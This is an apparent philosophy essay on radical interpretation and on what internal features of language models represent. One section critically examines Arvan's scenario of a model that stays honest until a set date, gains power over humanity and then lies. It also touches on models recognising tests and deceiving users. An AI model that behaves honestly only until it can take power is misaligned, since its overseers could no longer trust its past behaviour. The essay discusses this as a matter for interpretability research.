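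That charge seems too strong against teleosemantics. We can describe how a frog's nerve cells move its tongue, and how this fed its ancestors, without saying that anything in the frog represents a fly. The requirement about the system's own standards is a bigger problem for language models, because the training procedure calculates the loss outside the network. Teleosemanticists would answer that a frog's state can be wrong even if the frog never notices that it has swallowed a pellet instead of a fly. So part of the disagreement between Wu and the teleosemanticists is about how much a system must do with its errors before they count as its own.

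The "Paris" feature might also represent something other than the three things a researcher thought to compare. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that training could lead models to track aspects of the world that matter for prediction or reward but match no human concept. "Paris" would then be the closest English word for what the feature represents, and a model could use the feature correctly on texts where every English label made it look mistaken.

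## Choosing between interpretations that fit all the facts

A researcher who knew a network's behaviour, causal structure, training history and surroundings might still find that several interpretations fit. The "Paris" feature, for example, could represent the city or what informed people accept about the city. W. V. O. Quine, Donald Davidson and David Lewis each imagined an interpreter who starts with no knowledge of what a speaker means. They asked which principles the interpreter should use to choose between interpretations, and whether one interpretation has to be right.

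### A rabbit and its parts

Quine imagines a translator who meets a speaker of a completely unknown language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes his example. A rabbit runs past, the speaker says "Gavagai", and the translator writes down "Lo, a rabbit". She then points at other animals and asks "Gavagai?", and he agrees when she points at a rabbit but not when she points at an owl. But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also attached parts of it, such as an ear, so a second translator who wrote "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part" would expect the same answers.

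Quine argued that a translator can't settle whether "gavagai" means a whole rabbit or a rabbit-part by pointing to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one. If the speaker says yes, he seems to mean the whole rabbit, but this assumes that the translator has translated "is the same as" correctly. If the phrase means "is part of the same rabbit as", the answer fits rabbit-parts too. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to improve on this kind of test, while Christopher Hookway argued that someone could always save an odd translation like "rabbit-part" by changing the translation of other words.

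Noam Chomsky objected that every scientific theory goes beyond its evidence, so translation is no worse off than physics. Quine answered that translation has a further problem. Once we accept a physical theory, we take it to settle the physical facts. But two translators who agreed about all of those facts could still disagree about "gavagai", and no further fact would make either of them right. He called the ordinary gap between theory and evidence "underdetermination" and the lack of any fact about meaning "indeterminacy".

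Quine's conclusion depends on his view that only a speaker's dispositions to verbal behaviour are relevant to meaning. Interpretability researchers can also use facts about a network's internal states. Suppose a network counts the animals in a picture, and one of its states increases by one for each rabbit, however many ears and feet are visible. This favours "rabbit" over "rabbit-part". Someone could still say that the state counts groups of connected rabbit-parts, but the only reason to say so would be to preserve the alternative interpretation.

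### Making sense of the speaker

Davidson's interpreter also relies on behaviour, but she is allowed to know which sentences the speaker holds true. A speaker holds a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what he believes, so she has to work out both at once. Davidson's solution was the principle of charity, under which she interprets the speaker as a rational person whose beliefs are broadly like her own. If he says "Es regnet" whenever it rains, she assumes he has noticed the rain, so she takes the sentence to mean that it is raining.

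The principle of charity doesn't always single out one interpretation. Suppose someone calls emeralds "blue". She may mean green by "blue" and have a true belief about emeralds, or she may mean blue and have a false one. Davidson thought an interpreter could choose either reading, as long as they interpreted everything else to match.

The feature that activates on both coffee and coffins presents a similar choice. Davidson's principle of charity aims to make the speaker intelligible, which can involve attributing false beliefs to him. If it aimed instead to make as many of a system's states correct as possible, we would always choose the broader content, and no feature could misrepresent anything. But an interpreter who follows Davidson has to decide which mistakes are intelligible. This is harder when interpreting a language model than a person, because we know less about the mistakes a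 model would naturally make.

Davidson accepted another kind of indeterminacy. We could take "Rome" to refer to the area 100 miles south of Rome, and take "is a city in Italy" to be true of areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. "Rome is a city in Italy" would still be true, and we could reinterpret the rest of the language in the same way. Davidson thought this was as harmless as being able to measure temperature in either Fahrenheit or Celsius.

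In *Radical Interpretation and the Permutation Principle*, Jackman questions whether such a reinterpretation fits the evidence equally well, because a theory of what makes sentences true is only part of a larger theory of behaviour. For example, a woman who says she wants to visit Rome buys a ticket to Rome. We could reinterpret her desires as well, but our explanation of her journey would then have to bring in a place that played no part in it.

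### All the physical facts about Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gave his interpreter every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and what he would do in other circumstances. Lewis wasn't proposing a practical way to find out what Karl thinks. He wanted to know how the physical facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means. He proposed six principles, which he took from our common-sense understanding of people:

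- Charity: Karl believes and desires what he ought to, allowing for his evidence and training.
- Rationalization: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
- Truthfulness: he and the people he talks to have a convention of speaking truthfully.
- Generativity: a finite and preferably simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences.
- Manifestation: his beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say.
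- Triangle: his beliefs and desires are the same whether we express them in his language or in ours.

Lewis's version of charity requires us to attribute to Karl the errors we would have made with his evidence. By the same standard, a model whose training texts nearly all repeated a myth should count as believing it.

To satisfy the rationalization principle, Karl must choose the action with the highest expected value, given his beliefs and desires. But different combinations of belief and desire can recommend the same action. Suppose he takes an umbrella:

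| | First interpretation | Second interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rain, according to Karl | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Value to him of having the umbrella if it rains | 2 | 5 |
| Cost to him of carrying it if it stays dry | 1 | 0.625 |
| Expected benefit | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 0.2 × 5 = 1 |
| Expected cost | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5 |

If we rescale all his other desires about wet and dry weather in the same way, both interpretations will fit every choice he makes that depends on the weather. Charity can help us choose between them, because the clouds may have given him good reason to think the chance of rain was 0.5, or it may be strange to mind getting wet as much as the second interpretation implies. An interpreter has less basis for choosing when a system's goals may be unlike ours.

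Lewis preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires from all his behaviour before working out what his words mean. This is difficult with a chatbot, since nearly everything it does is produce text. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he added that he had stated the problem in an "unduly individualistic" way, because there are other beings of Karl's kind. For a neural network, the relevant kind isn't obvious. It might include only networks with the same training, or every network that does the same task.

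Lewis accepted that some indeterminacy would remain. The meanings of whole sentences might not determine the meanings of their parts, as with "gavagai". When no interpretation satisfies every principle perfectly, several compromises may be equally good, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he refused to accept that two interpretations could satisfy every principle perfectly and still disagree about what Karl believed. He wrote that anyone who proved this could happen would have proved that we had not yet found all the principles. He called this a credo, and it expresses confidence more than it gives an argument.

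### Why plus might beat quus

Hilary Putnam later argued that adding principles could never be enough, because we would have to state them in words, and those words could be reinterpreted too. Lewis responded by adding a constraint that comes from the world. He held that some properties are more natural than others, and that when several candidates fit a speaker's use of a word, the word refers to the most natural one. For example, suppose something is "grue" if it is green before some future time or blue after it. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue. But green things resemble one another in a way that grue things don't, so "green" means green rather than grue. According to Lewis, naturalness constrains meaning whether or not anyone states the constraint, so reinterpreting the word "natural" would make no difference.

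He applied this to plus and quus in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. People who add go on in the same way when the numbers get large, whereas quadding is "worse by a disjunction". On his view, we therefore mean addition, although our past sums and dispositions fit both.

Paul Boghossian objects that he sees no obvious notion of naturalness that covers both properties and mathematical functions. We can explain why green is more natural than grue by appealing to similarity or to laws of nature, but functions are abstract and don't resemble one another the way emeralds do. Lewis could reply that quaddition needs a longer definition than addition. But the length of a definition depends on the terms we start with, so he would also need to show that some starting terms are better than others.

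Another objection is that we know what we mean without working it out. Someone who answers 125 doesn't survey her past sums and infer that addition is the simplest explanation of them. Lewis could reply that she needn't know what makes it true that she means addition, just as people knew there was water in a glass before they knew about H₂O. That answers part of the objection, but he would still have to explain why people are usually right about what they mean if their meaning depends on an objective ranking they have never considered. The objection matters less for features, since no one assumes they have self-knowledge that needs explaining, and researchers already infer their labels from evidence.

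The Encyclopedia also describes a proposal by James Shaw, who thinks we mean addition because it is the most regular and uniform way to continue our clearly good answers. He uses "regular" and "uniform" in their everyday senses, which avoids Lewis's metaphysics. But the continuations that count as regular may differ for people and neural networks.

### Simple for people or simple for the network

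Nelson Goodman, who invented "grue", also defined "bleen", which applies to things that are blue before the chosen time or green after it. Someone who grew up with these words could call "green" the complicated word, because it means "grue before that time and bleen after it". The length of a definition therefore can't show which property is simpler unless we agree on a starting vocabulary.

Othello-GPT is a real example. To someone who thinks in colours, "mine" seems strange because it switches between black and white every turn, but "black" seems equally strange to someone who thinks in terms of "mine" and "yours". Human players would naturally describe the board by colour, although "mine" and "yours" fit the network better. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) use this case to show how easily researchers can project their own concepts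 onto a model.

Choosing labels only by what people find simple would therefore be a mistake. What a network learns easily might be a better guide, but nobody has a precise general measure of this. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result, is one formal measure of simplicity. In an online discussion of AI risk, the researcher Nora Belrose wrote that neural networks are biased towards simple functions in some sense, but that she would be shocked if this bias had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity. The modular addition networks suggest why it might not. A program can add two numbers and take the remainder in one short line, but many of the networks learned to use circles.

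We also can't use ease of learning to choose between contents that require the same weights. We could say that a "Paris" feature represents the city, or that it represents the contexts in which people mention the city. If the feature would be active on exactly the same texts either way, the network has only one thing to learn. The city might still be the better interpretation by Lewis's standard of naturalness, because the contexts are a mixed collection. Ease of learning helps us predict a network's pattern of activity, while naturalness is supposed to help us choose between contents that fit that pattern.

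The two standards might give the same answers if large models and people both come to divide up the world as it really is. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) suggests that larger models could be easier to interpret because their extra capacity may let them converge on simpler, shared structure. This suggestion is speculative, and the results of Gröger and colleagues cast doubt on how similar large models are.

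### A log of beliefs and goals

David Chalmers wants to apply radical interpretation to AI systems. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that knowing which concepts are active in a system is not enough, because a system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". He uses the term "propositional attitudes" for relations to a whole claim, such as believing it or wanting it to be true. To avoid debates about whether AI systems have minds, he applies the term broadly enough that even a thermostat can have the goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees.

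Chalmers proposes building a "thought log", a running record of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, a judgement that moving the queen to f8 gives an 80 per cent chance of winning, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. More advanced versions would also record the system's reasons and the mechanisms behind each attitude. No log could be complete, because a system that believes one thing arguably also believes endless trivial consequences of it, but the log could be limited to judgements that are active at the time.

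Chalmers's interpreter starts with a system's computational facts, including its weights, activations and history, and relevant facts about its environment. Researchers can know nearly all of the computational facts about a network, so the task is more realistic for AI than for Karl. But current methods are far from producing a general log. For example, Chalmers describes a method by Feng and colleagues that can report only the kinds of claim its designers anticipated. It uses one probe to find names, another to find countries, and a third to match them, so it can report that Greg lives in Italy.

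*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, objects that there may be no unique log of a system's attitudes to recover. Davidson thought that a system's attitudes are whichever ones the best interpretation attributes to it. If he was right, several incompatible sets of attitudes might satisfy every constraint equally well, and the log's contents would then depend partly on its designers' choices. The abstract concludes that we must either give up Davidson's view or find stricter constraints.

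The objection does not apply directly to Chalmers, because he leaves open which theory of content is right. He notes that many philosophers now explain content by combining what a state carries information about with how the system uses it. But changing the theory may not settle what a state represents, since information and use together can also fit more than one content, as they do for the "Paris" feature.

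Experiments can settle some of these choices. A chess program's moves might fit either a high estimate of its chance of winning and a mild desire to win, or a low estimate and a strong desire. A researcher could change how much a win is worth without changing the position. An internal state that represents the chance of winning should then stay the same, while one that represents the value of winning should change.

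Friedman and Duede recommend a similar approach for distinguishing belief from acceptance. They use "accept" to mean treating a claim as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A person might accept that a ladder is safe when changing a light bulb but not when carrying a child. Acceptance varies with the stakes, while belief should respond to evidence. Friedman and Duede argue that probes are too coarse to show the difference, and that researchers need to observe a model's behaviour in many contexts.

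If several logs still fit after such tests, researchers could record only what the logs have in common. The logs might all include the goal of winning but differ on whether the program wants to win for its own sake or because training rewarded it. Leaving out why the program wants to win would make the record less informative, but researchers would not have to choose arbitrarily between the logs.

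### Does underdetermination make interpretation impossible?

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, draws a much stronger conclusion in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025), an opinion article in Scientific American. He argues that researchers can never reliably tell what a language model has learned. In his example, a model might have learned to tell people the truth, or to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026 and then to lie. Everything the model did before that date would fit both functions. Arvan argues that infinitely many functions of the second kind fit any evidence researchers could collect from a model's behaviour or internals. The date has passed, but anyone could restate the argument with a later one.

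Arvan's problem differs from Quine's because Arvan's two functions lead to different predictions once the date arrives, whereas the two translations of "gavagai" never do. Arvan is therefore describing underdetermination, not indeterminacy. There is a fact about what the model would do, but researchers may not know it in time.

He exaggerates when he calls the possible prompts uncountable. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different prompts of 1,000 tokens, which is far too many to test but still finite. More importantly, researchers can examine the inside of a model as well as its answers. If its weights stay the same, it can change its behaviour on a certain date only if its input indicates the date and something inside it responds. Researchers can look for such a response and give the model prompts with later dates. This wouldn't rule out every hidden condition,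 but it would give them evidence that past answers alone could not.

Arvan also holds that a model is always far more likely to be misaligned than aligned, because the misaligned functions that fit the evidence vastly outnumber the aligned ones. This assumes that we should give every function the same weight, which would make it impossible to learn from experience. Suppose a model either lies or tells the truth each day. Over ten days, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sequences, and only one is honest throughout. If they are all equally likely, the chance of ten honest days is 1 in 1,024, however long the model has already been honest. By the same reasoning, the chance of the sun rising on each of the next ten days is also 1 in 1,024.

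A traditional alternative is Laplace's rule. If we start with no idea how often the model lies and then see n honest days in a row, it gives

chance that the next day is honest = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

chance that the next k days are all honest = (n + 1)/(n + k + 1)

By Laplace's rule, a model that has been honest for 1,000 days has about a 99.9 per cent chance of being honest the next day, but only about a 50 per cent chance of being honest on all of the next 1,000. So even if we reject Arvan's way of counting, a good record does not guarantee good behaviour for long. The rule also assumes that future days will be like past ones, and Arvan's main worry is about a day that is different because the model has gained power.

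Arvan's argument applies equally to people and to the rest of science. A colleague's past honesty is consistent with her being honest only until she becomes the boss, and past observations of gravity are consistent with its stopping next year. Arvan might accept the point about people, since he thinks we can make AI systems behave well enough only as we do with people, through policing, the military and social incentives. But our evidence that incentives work also comes from the past, so by his argument we can't rule out that a system responds to punishment only until it gains power. Arvan also says that models engage in deception and know when someone is testing them. His argument would make these interpretations as unreliable as any other.

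A more modest version of his conclusion still holds. Models may recognise tests, and no test can fully reproduce a situation in which a model really has great power. Physicists don't face the first difficulty, because gravity doesn't respond to being tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) adds that explanations of a network that fit the observed data equally well can differ without limit on new data. It also warns that researchers become more likely to find a spurious explanation as they consider a larger and more complex set of possibilities. Méloux and colleagues found the problem in very small networks, and they argue that anyone who thinks it goes away in larger ones needs to show why.

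Researchers can make useful predictions without a unique interpretation if all the interpretations that fit the evidence lead to the same predictions in the cases that matter. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) discusses constructive empiricism, the view that a scientific theory can be acceptable because it correctly predicts what we observe, even if we don't believe its claims about what we can't observe. On this view, researchers can use an autoencoder's features to predict and control a model without claiming that those features are the model's real concepts. But if one interpretation implies that a model will stay honest if given more power and another implies that it won't, researchers need to find out which is right.

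### Living with several interpretations

Daniel Dennett thought that the remaining indeterminacy was harmless. In "Real Patterns" (1991), he argued that a pattern is real if we can use it to describe data more briefly than a full list would. Suppose a feature is active or inactive on each of 10,000 passages. A full list takes 10,000 bits. If the label "Golden Gate Bridge" is right about all but 100 passages, we need only the label and about 800 bits to identify the exceptions. A more complicated label with only 20 exceptions would need about 200 bits to identify them, so the total description would be shorter if the label itself were less than about 600 bits longer. If it were about 600 bits longer, the two descriptions would be about the same length, and both would pick out a real pattern.

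This is a sensible way to think about labels that differ slightly, or about rabbits and rabbit-parts. But Dennett allowed that two good interpretations of a person could make different predictions, with no deeper fact about which gave the person's real beliefs. That would matter if one label for a feature were "deceiving the user" and the other were "playing a role the user asked for". Both might compress the existing data equally well, but someone deciding whether to trust the model would need to know what it does when nobody has asked it to play a role.

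Others, including Egan, hold that the right content depends on what we want to explain. In *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, Browning and Theunissen also favour a pragmatic approach that allows more than one kind of interpretation. They borrow it from social scientists, who have long had to decide whether to call unfamiliar behaviour in other cultures irrational. Belrose similarly regards goals as fictions that are somewhat useful for predicting what a system will do in some situations.

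This explains why different labels can suit different jobs, but a purpose shouldn't settle every disagreement. It might suit a company to call a model's false statements role-play and a critic to call them lies, but both would still have to say what the model does in cases where the two descriptions imply different behaviour. If there are no such cases, letting the purpose decide doesn't make predictions worse, but it does mean giving up the idea that the label reports a fact about the model alone.

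A third group of philosophers thinks that meaning is real but that we can't explain it in other terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Boghossian's argument that if there are definite facts about meaning, they cannot be fixed by facts that don't already involve meaning. If he is right, knowing everything about a model's weights, training and surroundings might not settle what its features represent. Kripke called it desperate to treat meaning as a basic state of its own kind, because this leaves the nature of that state mysterious. Colin McGinn replied that Kripke's sceptic had simply assumed that meaning must reduce to something else.

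Not everyone who holds this view denies that other facts fix meaning, and some think we can still say a lot about what meaning requires. Claudine Verheggen, building on Davidson, argues that someone can have thoughts and a language only if she interacts with another person and with things they share, and understands that she could be wrong. A single feature does none of this, so on her account it could not have meaning by itself. Her argument leaves more room for a whole system that talks to people about a shared world. Crispin Wright suggests that what a speaker means depends on her own best judgement about it. This also gives us no way to label a feature, because a feature makes no judgements.
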